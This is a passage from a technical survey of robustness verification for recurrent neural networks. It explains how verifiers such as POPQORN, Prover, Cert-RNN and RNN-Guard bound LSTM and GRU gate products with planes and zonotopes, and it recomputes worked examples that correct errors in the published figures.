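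All these gaps are proportional to the width of each factor's range, so splitting one range in half halves the gap. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound* (2024) uses this splitting in a verifier called GenBaB, which handles the multiplications in LSTMs, among other operations.

For a gate product, $a$ is $\sigma(x)$ and $b$ is either $y$ or $\tanh(y)$, so a McCormick plane in $a$ and $b$ is still nonlinear in $x$ and perhaps in $y$. The verifier has to replace $\sigma(x)$ and $\tanh(y)$ with lines, choosing upper or lower lines by the signs of the coefficients. The resulting plane in $x$ and $y$ is valid, but relaxing the multiplication and the activation functions separately adds slack at both stages. Fitting a plane directly to the surface $\sigma(x)\tanh(y)$ avoids this two-stage relaxation. The best direct plane is at least as tight in volume, since the two-stage plane is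 one of the candidates.

### Why the best plane has no general formula

Finding the best line for a function of one variable is a small problem. The upper line for tanh, for example, requires solving one equation for one tangent point. Ryou and colleagues count six unknowns in the search for a lower plane for $\sigma(x)\tanh(y)$: the plane's three coefficients, the two coordinates of a point that varies over the box, and a multiplier for the constraint.

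The shape of the surface also makes it hard to guess where the plane should touch it. Along $y$, $\sigma(x)\tanh(y)$ is concave for $y > 0$ and convex for $y < 0$. Along $x$, its curvature has the sign of $(1 - 2\sigma(x))\tanh(y)$, which flips when either variable crosses zero. Depending on the box, the best plane may touch the surface at corners, along an edge or in the interior.

The surface $\sigma(x)\,y$ is simpler because it has the same kind of curvature everywhere. Its second derivative in $y$ is zero and its mixed derivative is $\sigma(x)(1 - \sigma(x))$, so the determinant of the matrix of second derivatives (the Hessian) is

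$$-\big(\sigma(x)(1 - \sigma(x))\big)^2 < 0.$$

A negative determinant means that every point is a saddle, where the surface bends up in one direction and down in another. A plane tangent to the surface at an interior point always cuts through it, so a valid bounding plane can touch the surface only on the edge of the box.

Some boxes do allow a formula. If $x$ and $y$ are both non-negative throughout the box, $\sigma(x)\tanh(y)$ is concave along each axis, and so is its gap to any plane. The smallest gap is therefore at a corner, so a plane that is a lower bound at all four corners is a lower bound on the whole box. One such plane passes through the surface at $(l_x, l_y)$, $(u_x, l_y)$ and $(l_x, u_y)$. It is the first McCormick plane with $\sigma$ and $\tanh$ replaced by their chords. Cert-RNN, a verifier that propagates zonotopes forward, also uses case distinctions to bound products,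 but the general-purpose back-substitution verifiers search for planes numerically.

### POPQORN's planes and the LSTM chain

Ko and colleagues note that at least one pair of bounding planes always exists, because a continuous function on a closed box has a maximum and a minimum, and these two constants define horizontal planes. To get tighter bounds, they treat the three coefficients of each plane as unknowns in a constrained optimisation problem and solve it by gradient descent, separately for every neuron and every product. Ryou and colleagues object that this search takes a lot of computation and is not guaranteed to converge to the best plane.

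An appendix to POPQORN compares constants, lines and planes as relaxations. The output product $\sigma(o)\tanh(c)$ on the box $o \in [0.4, 1.6]$, $c \in [0.227, 0.767]$ illustrates how they differ. The surface has a mean height of about 0.327 on this box. Both variables are positive, so the corner rule gives the best lower bound of each kind exactly.

| Lower bound | Height at the centre of the box | Mean gap to the surface |
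|---|---|---|
| constant | 0.134 | 0.194 |
| line in $o$ | 0.160 | 0.168 |
| line in $c$ | 0.260 | 0.067 |
| plane in $o$ and $c$ | 0.286 | 0.041 |

The line in $c$ removes most of the gap because $\tanh(c)$ varies more than $\sigma(o)$ on this box. The plane cuts the remaining gap by about 40%. These proportions depend on the box, and on some boxes a line in one variable does as well as any plane. One example is the averaged McCormick plane above, which does not depend on the gate.

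Once the planes are known, they chain backwards much as lines do in a vanilla RNN. The verifier now carries two coefficient rows, $\mu^{(t)}$ for the hidden state $h^{(t)}$ and $\nu^{(t)}$ for the cell state $c^{(t)}$. It starts with $\mu^{(m)}$ equal to row $j$ of $W_F$ and $\nu^{(m)} = 0$. Let $A^O, B^O, C^O$ be the plane coefficients for the output product, with one entry per hidden unit, and let the superscripts $F$ and $I$ mark the forget and input products. For an upper bound, each step goes as follows:

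1. **Output gate.** For each unit $r$, take the upper plane for $\sigma(o_0)\tanh(c)$ if $\mu_r^{(t)} \ge 0$ and the lower plane otherwise. This gives a row $\lambda^o = \mu^{(t)} \odot A^O$ for $o_0^{(t)}$ and a row $\mu^{(t)} \odot B^O$ for $c^{(t)}$.
2. **Cell state.** Add the two rows that now multiply $c^{(t)}$, giving $\eta = \nu^{(t)} + \mu^{(t)} \odot B^O$. The cell state is an exact sum of the forget product and the input product, so both inherit $\eta$.
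3. **Forget and input gates.** Choose the planes for both products by the sign of $\eta_r$. The rows are $\lambda^f = \eta \odot A^F$ for $f_0$, $\lambda^i = \eta \odot A^I$ for $i_0$ and $\lambda^{\tilde c} = \eta \odot B^I$ for $\tilde c_0$. The old cell state gets $\nu^{(t-1)} = \eta \odot B^F$.
4. **Weights.** Insert the definitions of the four pre-activations, which are exact. The old hidden state gets

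$$\mu^{(t-1)} = \lambda^o U_o + \lambda^f U_f + \lambda^i U_i + \lambda^{\tilde c} U_{\tilde c},$$

and the frame $x^{(t)}$ gets a row $\omega^{(t)}$, the same sum with $W$ in place of $U$.

Collecting the constants of step $t$ (from the planes and the biases) in $\kappa^{(t)}$ gives the final bound

$$\gamma_j^U = \mu^{(0)} h^{(0)} + \nu^{(0)} c^{(0)} + \sum_{t=1}^{m} \left(\omega^{(t)} x_0^{(t)} + \epsilon\,\|\omega^{(t)}\|_q + \kappa^{(t)}\right) + b_{F,j}.$$

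The bound has the same form as the vanilla bound, with an extra term for the initial cell state. Step 2 adds the rows before checking signs because positive and negative coefficients for the same cell state can partly cancel. Choosing planes for each contribution separately would relax the cell state in both directions and loosen the bound.

The planes depend on intervals for $f_0$, $i_0$, $\tilde c_0$, $o_0$ and $c$, so each hidden unit needs five intervals at each step, compared with one in a vanilla RNN. Within a step, the verifier first bounds the four pre-activations, then finds planes for the forget and input products and uses them to bound $c^{(t)}$. It needs this bound to fit the plane for the output product.

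Each substitution also multiplies by four pairs of weight matrices instead of one. Together these factors raise the matrix work to roughly twenty times that of a vanilla RNN of the same size. That is still only about 300 million multiplications for the 14-frame, 32-unit network from the previous section.

Deriving the planes takes most of the computation. Each unit needs six planes per time step, two for each of its three products, for a total of up to 2,688 in that network. The verifier has to derive new planes for every $\epsilon$ in the bisection.

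### How the GRU differs

The GRU has no separate cell state, so the verifier carries only $\mu^{(t)}$, and the GRU bound of Ko and colleagues has no term for an initial cell state. The same two types of surface suffice because, using $1 - \sigma(v) = \sigma(-v)$, the three products can be written as $\sigma(z_0)\tanh(\tilde h_0)$, $\sigma(-z_0)\,h^{(t-1)}$ and $\sigma(r_0)\,h^{(t-1)}$.

The order of substitution changes because one product is nested inside another. The verifier first relaxes the two products with the update gate, choosing both planes by the sign of $\mu_r^{(t)}$. This leaves coefficients for $z_0$, $\tilde h_0$ and $h^{(t-1)}$. The verifier then substitutes the definition of $\tilde h_0$, which introduces the reset product $r \odot h^{(t-1)}$, multiplied by $U$. It relaxes this product with planes chosen by the signs of the new row, then substitutes the definitions of $z_0$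 and $r_0$. The coefficients of the old hidden state come from both products in which it is a factor and from both gates.

The update gate appears in two products, and relaxing them separately can lose the fact that the weights $z$ and $1 - z$ add up to one. If $z$ lies in $[0, 1]$ and both $\tilde h$ and the old state $h$ lie in $[-1, 1]$, the new state is a weighted average of $\tilde h$ and $h$, so it can't exceed 1. But bounding each product by a constant gives an upper bound of 2.

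McCormick planes can recover the exact answer, since the right-hand sides of $z \tilde h \le z$ and $(1-z) h \le 1 - z$ add up to 1. Combining $z \tilde h \le z$ with the other upper plane for the second product, $(1-z)h \le z + h$, gives $2z + h$, which can be as large as 3. How loose the GRU bound is thus depends on how the planes for the two products combine, and a method that fits each plane separately doesn't check this.

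### Prover: sampling, a linear program and an exact shift

Ryou and colleagues' verifier, Prover, replaces gradient descent with a method that has a guarantee. On the box $B = [l_x, u_x] \times [l_y, u_y]$, the ideal lower plane for a product $f$ minimises the volume between surface and plane:

$$\min_{A, B, C} \int_{B} \big(f(x,y) - (Ax + By + C)\big)\,dx\,dy \quad \text{subject to} \quad Ax + By + C \le f(x,y) \text{ on the whole box.}$$

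The constraint covers infinitely many points, so Prover draws $n$ points uniformly from the box (100 in the experiments), replaces the integral with a sum over them and imposes the constraint only at those points. The objective and constraints are linear in the unknowns, so this is a linear program. It has three unknowns and $n$ constraints, so a standard solver finds its exact optimum quickly. Prover finds the upper plane by solving the mirrored problem.

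Minimising the volume is the same as making the plane as high as possible at the centre of the box, because the integral of $f$ doesn't depend on the plane and the plane's mean height over the box is its height at the centre. In the sampled version, the average position of the sample points takes the place of the centre.

A plane that stays below the surface at 100 points may poke through it between them. Prover computes the worst violation over the whole box,

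$$\Delta = \min_{(x,y) \in B} F(x,y), \qquad F(x,y) = f(x,y) - (Ax + By + C),$$

and replaces $C$ with $C + \Delta$. An optimal plane for the linear program touches the surface at one or more of the sample points, because otherwise raising $C$ would improve it. So $\Delta$ is never positive and the shift never raises the plane. After the shift the plane touches the surface at its worst point, and $C$ is as good as it can be for the given slopes. Sampling error can only affect $A$ and $B$.

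To find $\Delta$ exactly, Prover uses the fact that a differentiable function on a closed box has its minimum at a corner, at a stationary point along an edge, or at a stationary point in the interior. For $f = \sigma(x)\tanh(y)$, write $s = \sigma(x)$ and $t = \tanh(y)$. The derivatives of $F$ are $s(1-s)t - A$ in $x$ and $s(1 - t^2) - B$ in $y$, which leads to the following candidates:

- On the edges where $x$ is fixed, $s$ is a constant and the candidates solve $1 - t^2 = B/s$.
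- On the edges where $y$ is fixed, $t$ is a constant and they solve $s(1-s) = A/t$.
- In the interior both derivatives vanish. Inserting $t = A/(s(1-s))$ from the $x$ equation into the other one and clearing denominators gives a quartic in $s$:

$$s^4 - (2 + B)s^3 + (1 + 2B)s^2 - Bs - A^2 = 0.$$

Each edge contributes at most two points and the quartic at most four. With the four corners, Prover evaluates $F$ at no more than 16 points and takes the smallest value.

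The product $\sigma(x)\,y$ takes less work. Subtracting a plane doesn't change the surface's second derivatives, so the determinant is still negative and $F$ has no interior minimum. On the edges where $x$ is fixed, $F$ is linear in $y$, so its minimum is at a corner. That leaves the corners and the solutions of $s(1-s) = A/y$ on the other two edges, at most eight points in total.

These formulas make the shift exact in real arithmetic. A program finds the roots numerically, however, and a missed root or one with a large error could leave the plane slightly too high. Adding candidate points inside the box can only bring the computed minimum closer to the true one, because $F$ is at least the true minimum everywhere in the box.

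### What the optimality theorem promises

Ryou and colleagues adapt a theorem from earlier work on certifying image classifiers against geometric perturbations. It states that for every $\delta > 0$ there is a number $N_\delta$ such that, with more than $N_\delta$ sample points, the volume between the plane and the surface is, with high probability, within $\delta$ of the smallest possible volume.

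The theorem as stated gives no formula for $N_\delta$, so it doesn't bound the error for 100 sampled points. The planes are sound for any number of samples, because the shift corrects any violation. The theorem also covers only the volume for one product on one box, and individually optimal planes, like individually optimal lines, can combine into a weak certificate. Ryou and colleagues call choosing planes this way greedy and later learn a mixture of several planes per product.

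In *Tighter Truncated Rectangular Prism Approximation for RNN Robustness Verification*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026) criticise Prover for fitting the upper and lower planes separately. Their verifier, DeepPrism, minimises the volume between the two planes, which equals the area of the box times the distance between the planes at its centre. They argue that solving for both planes in one linear program coordinates them.

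Their formulas don't support that argument. The distance at the centre is the upper plane's height minus the lower plane's, and no constraint involves both planes, so the joint program splits into two independent ones with the same solutions. The volume objective is also Prover's original integral in another form. Using the exact centre removes the sampling error from the objective, but the constraints still need sample points and the same shift.

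DeepPrism differs more in that it also penalises surface area. In practice it adds up how far each plane's corner values lie from its value at the centre, which favours flatter planes. The height has weight 0.674 and the spread of the corners has weight 0.326. Lin and colleagues chose these weights by searching in steps of 0.001 for the best average certification margin. The penalty can distinguish planes of equal volume, such as the two McCormick planes, but a flatter plane isn't necessarily the one needed to prove a particular robustness claim.

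### A one-cell example, recomputed

The small LSTM cell for which Ryou and colleagues' first bounds failed to prove $h_2 > h_1$ shows where planes lose precision. Its single input $x$ lies in $[-1.2, 1.2]$, and all gates share the same pre-activations, which are $x$ for unit 1 and $0.5x + 1$ for unit 2. There is no earlier cell state, so the cell computes

$$c = \sigma(i)\tanh(\tilde c), \qquad h = \sigma(o)\tanh(c),$$

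with $i$, $\tilde c$ and $o$ standing for the pre-activations.

Some of the published numbers are inconsistent with these equations. The paper gives $[-0.79, 0.62]$ as the range of $c_2$. But the pre-activations of unit 2 lie in $[0.4, 1.6]$, where both factors of $c_2$ are positive and increase with $x$, so $c_2$ ranges from $\sigma(0.4)\tanh(0.4) \approx 0.227$ to $\sigma(1.6)\tanh(1.6) \approx 0.767$. The published lower bound is valid but loose, and the upper bound is invalid because $c_2$ can exceed 0.62.

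The printed planes are more trustworthy. Since both variables are positive, the corner rule gives lower planes without any sampling:

$$c_2 \ge 0.074\, i_2 + 0.270\, \tilde c_2 + 0.090, \qquad h_2 \ge 0.043\, o_2 + 0.468\, c_2 + 0.010.$$

The paper has $0.07, 0.27, 0.09$ and $0.04, 0.46, 0.01$, which agree to within 0.01. This match depends on using the range $[0.227, 0.767]$ for $c_2$. On the printed range, the plane for $h_2$ fails badly. At $o_2 = 1.6$ and $c_2 = -0.79$, the plane is at $-0.29$ and the surface is at $-0.55$. Probably the program used the correct range and the paper misreports it.

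For unit 1 the paper gives the upper planes

$$c_1 \le -0.04\, i_1 + 0.38\, \tilde c_1 + 0.25, \qquad h_1 \le -0.09\, o_1 + 0.66\, c_1 + 0.14.$$

With these two-decimal coefficients, the plane for $c_1$ lies up to 0.007 below the surface near $i_1 = 1.2$, $\tilde c_1 = 0.89$. Rounding could explain an error this small. The error doesn't affect the example, where $i_1$ and $\tilde c_1$ both equal $x$ and the bound holds for every allowed $x$.

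Substituting the four printed planes gives

$$\begin{aligned}
h_2 &\ge 0.196\,(0.5x + 1) + 0.051 = 0.098x + 0.248,\\
h_1 &\le 0.134x + 0.305,\\
h_2 - h_1 &\ge -0.036x - 0.057 \ge -0.10.
\end{aligned}$$

The paper arrives at $-0.11$, but its intermediate steps are inconsistent. It goes from $0.20\,(0.5x + 1) - 0.13x - 0.10$, which equals $-0.03x + 0.10$, to $-0.03x - 0.08$. If the first expression were correct, it would be at least 0.06 and would already prove the claim. The constant $-0.10$ in that expression should be about $-0.25$.

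The corrected calculation supports the paper's conclusion that these planes fail to prove robustness. The slack is about 0.20 relative to the true minimum, which is about $+0.10$ at $x = 1.2$. Comparing each plane with the true value at that point shows where the slack arises.

| Relaxed quantity at $x = 1.2$ | Value from the plane | True value | Contribution to the slack |
|---|---|---|---|
| $c_2$, from below | 0.634 | 0.767 | 0.061 |
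| $h_2$, given the true $c_2$ | 0.427 | 0.537 | 0.110 |
| $c_1$, from above | 0.658 | 0.641 | 0.011 |
| $h_1$, given the true $c_1$ | 0.455 | 0.434 | 0.020 |

The bounds on $h_2$ and $h_1$ multiply the errors in $c_2$ and $c_1$ by 0.46 and 0.66. Unit 2 accounts for about five sixths of the slack, and its planes are loosest where the difference between the outputs is smallest.

Other planes for unit 2 are exact at $x = 1.2$ and enclose the same volume, so minimizing volume does not favor either choice. They pass through the corner where both variables are largest instead of the one where both are smallest. Using them for both $c_2$ and $h_2$ raises the bound on $h_2 - h_1$ to $0.07$ at $x = 1.2$ but lowers it to $-0.19$ at $x = -1.2$. Prover searches between such planes by learning how to mix them.

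Because this network has only one input, its outputs can also be used to test how much precision the planes lose. As a function of $x$, $h_2$ lies above the line joining its end values, 0.134 and 0.537, while $h_1$ lies below the line joining its end values, $-0.044$ and 0.434. The gap between these lines falls from 0.178 to 0.102, so $h_2 - h_1$ is at least 0.102, which is its exact minimum. Bounding each output by one line in $x$ is therefore enough to prove the claim without losing any precision.

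The planes do worse because each must hold on a whole box. For example, the plane for $c_2$ has to stay below the surface at $i_2 = 1.6$, $\tilde c_2 = 0.4$, even though the two pre-activations are always equal in this network. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) lists this loss of correlation as a source of looseness in convex relaxations, and notes that loose bounds in early layers loosen later ones, which can be a problem for recurrent networks.

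The one-line shortcut doesn't apply to a real LSTM, whose gates apply different weights to many inputs. The gates still share the same frame and hidden state, so some corners of each box may again be unreachable. Back-substitution accounts for the shared inputs when it combines coefficients, but only after the planes are fixed.

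## Methods that carry a set of hidden states forward in time

Back-substitution runs from the output towards the input, and it repeats that pass for every neuron whose range it needs. A verifier can also work forward from the set of allowed inputs, computing at each frame a set that contains every hidden state the network can reach. After the last frame, it checks whether every state in the set leads to the correct class.

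### Zonotopes

Du, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Cert-RNN*, describe the reachable states with a zonotope,

$$h = \alpha_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{N} \alpha_i e_i, \qquad e_i \in [-1, 1].$$

The centre $\alpha_0$ and the deviations $\alpha_i$ are vectors with one entry per neuron. Each error term $e_i$ is an unknown number that has the same value in every neuron's expression. The value of neuron $k$ lies in the interval $\alpha_{0k} \pm \sum_i |\alpha_{ik}|$.

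With $p = \infty$, the allowed inputs form a zonotope exactly, because entry $j$ of frame $t$ is $x_{0,j}^{(t)} + \epsilon\, e_{t,j}$. For other norms, Du and colleagues note that the $l_\infty$ ball contains every $l_p$ ball of the same radius, so an $l_\infty$ certificate also covers those. This is valid but loose. For a frame with 56 entries, the corners of the $l_\infty$ ball are $\sqrt{56} \approx 7.5$ times as far from the centre as the surface of the $l_2$ ball.

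An affine map loses nothing, since

$$W h + b = (W \alpha_0 + b) + \sum_i (W \alpha_i)\, e_i.$$

This step preserves dependencies between neurons because the neurons share error terms. In the feed-forward example from the first section, $x_3 = e_1 + e_2$ and $x_4 = e_1 - e_2$, so $e_2$ still cancels out of their sum.

### The transformer for tanh

A nonlinear operation turns a zonotope into a set of another shape, so the verifier has to enclose the result in a new zonotope. The rule for doing so is called an abstract transformer. For a function of one variable, it needs two parallel lines, $a x + C_1$ below the curve and $a x + C_2$ above it. The output is then

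$$a x + \frac{C_1 + C_2}{2} + \frac{C_2 - C_1}{2}\, e_{\text{new}}.$$

The term $a x$ preserves the dependence on all earlier error terms, and the new error term accounts for the distance between the lines.

Cert-RNN bounds tanh on $[l, u]$ between two lines with the slope of the chord, $a = (\tanh u - \tanh l)/(u - l)$. The curve has this slope at $-d$ and $d$. The lower line touches the curve at $-d$ and the upper line at $d$. If one of these points falls outside the interval, its line passes through the nearest end point of the curve instead.

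Du and colleagues illustrate the method on a network with two hidden units, initial state 0 and a single frame $(1, -1)$ with $\epsilon = 1$. The pre-activations are $2x_2$ and $x_1 - x_2 + 1$, so the zonotope before the tanh is

$$y_1 = -2 + 2e_2, \qquad y_2 = 3 + e_1 - e_2.$$

The first pre-activation lies in $[-4, 0]$. The chord has slope 0.250 and also serves as the upper line, with $C_2 = 0$. The lower line touches the curve at $-1.317$, which gives $C_1 = -0.537$. Treating the second unit, with range $[1, 5]$, the same way gives

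$$h_1 = -0.768 + 0.500\, e_2 + 0.269\, e_3, \qquad h_2 = 0.952 + 0.060\, e_1 - 0.060\, e_2 + 0.072\, e_4.$$

The class scores are $h_1$, which lies in $[-1.54, 0]$, and $h_2 + 1$, which lies in $[1.76, 2.14]$. The ranges don't overlap, so the network always predicts the second class.

The paper reaches the same conclusion with different numbers. It gives $[0.99, 1.37]$ as the range of the second score, but the unperturbed input scores $\tanh(3) + 1 \approx 1.995$, which is outside that range. The discrepancy arises because the paper's definition of the output zonotope omits the shift $(C_1 + C_2)/2$. A later paper that uses the same transformer includes the shift, so the omission may affect only the printed version.

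Du and colleagues choose the lines to make the new error term small. On $[-4, 0]$ its coefficient is 0.269 in Cert-RNN and 0.497 in DeepZ, an earlier zonotope verifier for feed-forward networks. DeepZ uses the smaller of tanh's slopes at the two end points, which here is almost zero. DeepZ's output range is exactly that of tanh, $[-0.999, 0]$, whereas Cert-RNN's extends to $-1.54$, a value that tanh can't take. But Cert-RNN keeps nearly all of the dependence on $e_2$, which DeepZ discards. Du and colleagues acknowledge that the smallest new error term may not give the smallest output range.

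The chord slope doesn't always minimise the new error term either. On $[-1, 1]$ it is 0.762, and the new term has coefficient 0.082. The POPQORN-style bounding lines for that interval, $0.816\,x \pm 0.055$, are also parallel and valid, and they reduce the coefficient by a third.

### The transformers for gate products

For a product of two varying signals, the transformer needs two parallel planes. The simplest version comes from splitting each factor into its midpoint and a deviation. If $a$ has midpoint $m_a$ and width $w_a$, and likewise for $b$, then

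$$ab = m_b\, a + m_a\, b - m_a m_b + (a - m_a)(b - m_b).$$

The last term lies between $-\tfrac14 w_a w_b$ and $\tfrac14 w_a w_b$, so one new error term covers it. The two planes are the averaged McCormick planes, which are parallel. For the forget gate and cell state in the previous section's example, the product lies within $0.55\,b \pm 0.25$.

Du and colleagues call this version Cert-RNN-Pre. It first relaxes the sigmoid and the tanh, each with its own error term, and then the multiplication. A product $\sigma(x)\tanh(y)$ therefore adds three error terms and $\sigma(x)\,y$ adds two. The full version of Cert-RNN fits planes directly to the surface and adds only one term per product. It chooses the planes by the signs of the ranges:

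- For $\sigma(x)\tanh(y)$ there are nine cases, since each of $x$ and $y$ can be non-negative, non-positive or of either sign. Symmetry reduces the work, because flipping the sign of $y$ flips the sign of the product.
- For $\sigma(x)\,y$ there are three cases, which depend only on the sign of $y$, since the sigmoid is always positive.

When $x$ and $y$ are both non-negative, the slopes are

$$A = \frac{(\sigma(u_x) - \sigma(l_x))(\tanh u_y + \tanh l_y)}{2(u_x - l_x)}, \qquad B = \frac{(\sigma(u_x) + \sigma(l_x))(\tanh u_y - \tanh l_y)}{2(u_y - l_y)}.$$

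These make the plane parallel to both lines joining opposite corners of the surface. The lower plane passes through the corners $(l_x, u_y)$ and $(u_x, l_y)$. On the box $[0.4, 1.6] \times [0.227, 0.767]$ from the previous section, its height at the centre is 0.286, the same as the best lower plane's, so requiring parallel planes does not increase the volume between the surface and the lower plane here.

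The upper plane is less reliable. The paper describes the surface as concave and places the plane at the point where a plane with these slopes is tangent to the surface. For non-negative $x$ and $y$, the surface is concave along each axis but can bend upwards in diagonal directions. On the box $[0, 0.5] \times [0, 0.5]$, the only point of tangency is near $(0.19, 0.23)$, and it is a saddle. The tangent plane there lies 0.006 below the surface at the corners $(0, 0)$ and $(0.5, 0.5)$, so it isn't an upper bound. A sound program would also have to check the corners and edges, as Prover does when it computes its shift.

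If $y$ can take either sign, Cert-RNN sets $A = 0$, so its planes depend on $\tanh(y)$ but not on the gate. This case arises whenever the candidate or the cell state can be positive or negative. The averaged McCormick planes would still depend on the gate unless the range of $\tanh(y)$ is symmetric around zero.

The paper lists GRUs as a future extension, but the slides by Du and colleagues describe the method as directly applicable to them. The slides seem right, since a GRU contains the same two kinds of product, and later work certified GRUs with these transformers.

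### Zonotopes compared with pairs of linear bounds

A zonotope stores one linear expression per neuron, using the error terms from the input and earlier relaxations. Back-substitution stores two expressions per neuron, using the neurons just before that one. Both methods account for quantities that appear in more than one place.

If a back-substitution verifier uses the same parallel lines as the zonotope, the two methods compute identical ranges for $p = \infty$. Back-substitution picks each neuron's line by the sign of its coefficient, so the constant that the neuron contributes to an upper bound is the coefficient times the midpoint of the two lines' constants, plus the absolute value of the coefficient times half the distance between them. In the zonotope, the neuron's constant and new error term together contribute the same amount. The ranges therefore match at the first step, which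 gives the same lines at the second, and so on to the output.

What back-substitution adds is the freedom to give the upper and lower lines different slopes. In the two-step ReLU network from the section on unrolling, with $h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)$ and $h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 + x_2)$, a zonotope with the closest parallel lines gives

$$h_1 = \tfrac14 + \tfrac12 e_1 + \tfrac14 e_3.$$

This ranges over $[-\tfrac12, 1]$, although a ReLU's output is never negative. The second pre-activation then ranges over $[-\tfrac32, 2]$ instead of $[-1, 2]$, and the upper bound on $h_2 - h_1$ is $\tfrac{23}{14} \approx 1.64$. Back-substitution gave a bound of $\tfrac43$ with the lower line $h_1 \ge 0$, which isn't parallel to the upper line.

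Running forward has less effect on the cost than one might expect. After $t-1$ steps, the hidden state of a vanilla RNN with $s$ units and $n$ numbers per frame depends on $(t-1)(n+s)$ error terms. Multiplying all of them by $U$ takes $(t-1)(n+s)s^2$ multiplications, and over $m$ steps this comes to

$$\tfrac12\, m(m-1)\, s^2 (n+s).$$

That is half as many multiplications as back-substitution needs with separate upper and lower bounds, and the number grows in the same way. For 14 frames of 56 numbers and 32 units, it is about 8 million. With LSTMs, Cert-RNN saves much more time because it computes its planes from formulas, whereas POPQORN runs gradient descent for each one.

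In the derivation by Ko and colleagues, POPQORN uses intervals only to choose its lines and planes, and it computes those intervals by back-substitution, in which correlated contributions can cancel. This doesn't match the explanation Du and colleagues give for POPQORN's smaller certified radii, which is that interval arithmetic loses the correlations between variables. But they describe POPQORN as propagating linear bounds when they introduce their experiments, and in their slides they blame its linear relaxations instead of interval arithmetic.

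Both methods do lose correlations in two places:

- **The planes.** Cert-RNN, like POPQORN, fits the planes for a product on a whole rectangle, including corners that the network may never reach.
- **The final check.** Cert-RNN's algorithm compares the lowest score of the correct class with the highest score of each other class, as POPQORN does. This discards the shared error terms just when they would help. Subtracting the two zonotopes first would require only
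$$\alpha_{c0} - \alpha_{i0} \ge \sum_j |\alpha_{cj} - \alpha_{ij}|,$$
which is never harder to satisfy, because $|a - b| \le |a| + |b|$.

Du and colleagues report larger average radii than POPQORN's on every model they tested with both verifiers, including vanilla RNNs. The claimed loss of correlations can't explain this, so the cause is more likely the choice of lines or a difference in implementation.

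They also state that POPQORN can't handle a perturbation of all frames. But both its bounds and its published radii cover that case.

### RNN-Guard and perturbations of every frame

Cert-RNN's main experiments change one frame at a time. The algorithm reports the smallest radius over all frames, so the guarantee does not cover an attacker who changes several words at once.

*RNN-Guard* (2023) covers the case in which every frame may change. Zhang, Du and colleagues prove that the set of sequences with one changed frame is a proper subset of those in which all frames may change, so robustness against the larger set implies robustness against the smaller one. The converse is false. Suppose the margin between two classes is $1.5 - x_1 - x_2$, the original input is $(0, 0)$ and $\epsilon = 1$. Changing one frame leaves a margin of at least 0.5, but changing both can reduce it to $-0.5$.

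The larger set is also harder to verify, because wider ranges need looser lines. For tanh, Cert-RNN's two lines are 0.08 apart on $[0, 1]$ and 0.28 apart on $[0, 2]$, so doubling the width makes the gap about 3.5 times as large.

RNN-Guard counters this with InterZono, the intersection of two zonotopes. The main zonotope comes from Cert-RNN's transformers and tracks the correlations. The support zonotope is a box that contains the exact output range of each operation, for example $[\tanh l, \tanh u]$. Each neuron's range runs from the larger of the two lower bounds to the smaller of the two upper bounds, and the verifier uses this range to choose the next lines.

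The box removes the impossible values that parallel lines introduce. In Cert-RNN's example, it cuts the range of $h_1$ from $[-1.54, 0]$ to $[-0.999, 0]$. In the two-step ReLU network, it restricts $h_1$ to $[0, 1]$, so the second pre-activation again ranges over $[-1, 2]$.

| Method | Upper bound on $h_2 - h_1$ |
|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 2 |
| Zonotope | 1.64 |
| InterZono | 1.5 |
| Back-substitution | 1.33 |
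| True maximum | 1 |

The box can help only at the next nonlinear operation, because an affine layer maps the two zonotopes separately and the box then behaves like interval arithmetic. Zhang, Du and colleagues prove that InterZono is at least as tight as its main zonotope after a nonlinear operation and has the same asymptotic complexity. Strictly, their theorem covers only the image of the intersection, not the image of the whole main zonotope as they state, because the lines need not hold outside the narrower range. That suffices for soundness, since the true states lie in the intersection.

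The experiments compare the two shapes on LSTMs and GRUs that classify movie reviews from Rotten Tomatoes and business reviews from Yelp. They measure certified accuracy, the share of test reviews that the verifier proves robust at a given perturbation size.

| Model and data | Ordinary accuracy | Certified with zonotope | Certified with InterZono |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, 32 units, Rotten Tomatoes | 73.8% | 6.8% | 14.8% |
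| LSTM, 32 units, Yelp | 72.4% | 15.7% | 27.4% |
| GRU, 32 units, Rotten Tomatoes | 73.5% | 17.4% | 17.8% |
| GRU, 32 units, Yelp | 71.3% | 21.7% | 22.1% |

The box roughly doubles the number of certificates for LSTMs and barely changes it for GRUs. Zhang, Du and colleagues attribute this to LSTMs having more nonlinear operations, but they don't test this. Running times were almost equal on Rotten Tomatoes and up to about 20% longer with InterZono on Yelp. They represented each word with 50 numbers for LSTMs and GRUs, instead of the 300 used for vanilla RNNs, because the larger models did not fit in GPU memory.

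They also trained networks to minimise the worst-case loss under InterZono's bounds. At a perturbation size of 0.03, these networks had certified accuracies between 64% and 68% on the two review datasets, compared with at most 0.5% for networks trained in the ordinary way. Adversarial training, which uses inputs produced by attacks, reached 50% on one small vanilla RNN but far less on most gated networks. Zhang, Du and colleagues conclude that existing defences lack robustness against changes to several frames. Low certified accuracy doesn't establish this, because the verifier is incomplete and can fail to certify inputs on which a network is robust. Training against the verifier also makes a network easier for that verifier to certify.

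RNN-Guard's claim to be the first certified defence for changes to several frames is too strong. POPQORN's bounds already cover such changes, and Du and colleagues had already run a smaller experiment of this kind with Cert-RNN on vanilla networks. For a network with 32 units that reads two frames, the average radius dropped from 0.0157 to 0.0126 when both frames could change.

### Exact methods for ReLU networks

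ReLU consists of two straight pieces, so a verifier can avoid relaxation altogether by stating which piece applies. For $y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ with $x \in [l, u]$ and $l < 0 < u$, this takes one variable $\delta$ that is either 0 or 1:

$$y \ge 0, \qquad y \ge x, \qquad y \le u\,\delta, \qquad y \le x - l(1 - \delta).$$

The constraints force $y = x$ if $\delta = 1$ and $y = 0$ if $\delta = 0$. Together with the network's weights, they form a mixed-integer linear program, and a solver can find the exact minimum of the margin between two classes. For the two-step network, the solver would return the true maximum of 1 for $h_2 - h_1$.

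Akintunde, Kevorchian, Lomuscio and Pirovano (2019) applied mixed-integer programming to recurrent networks in *Verification of RNN-Based Neural Agent-Environment Systems*. Their tool, RNSVerify, unrolls the recurrent network into a feed-forward network and verifies that. *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference* (Jacoby, Barrett and Katz, 2020) describes RNSVerify as the only general approach to RNN verification at the time.

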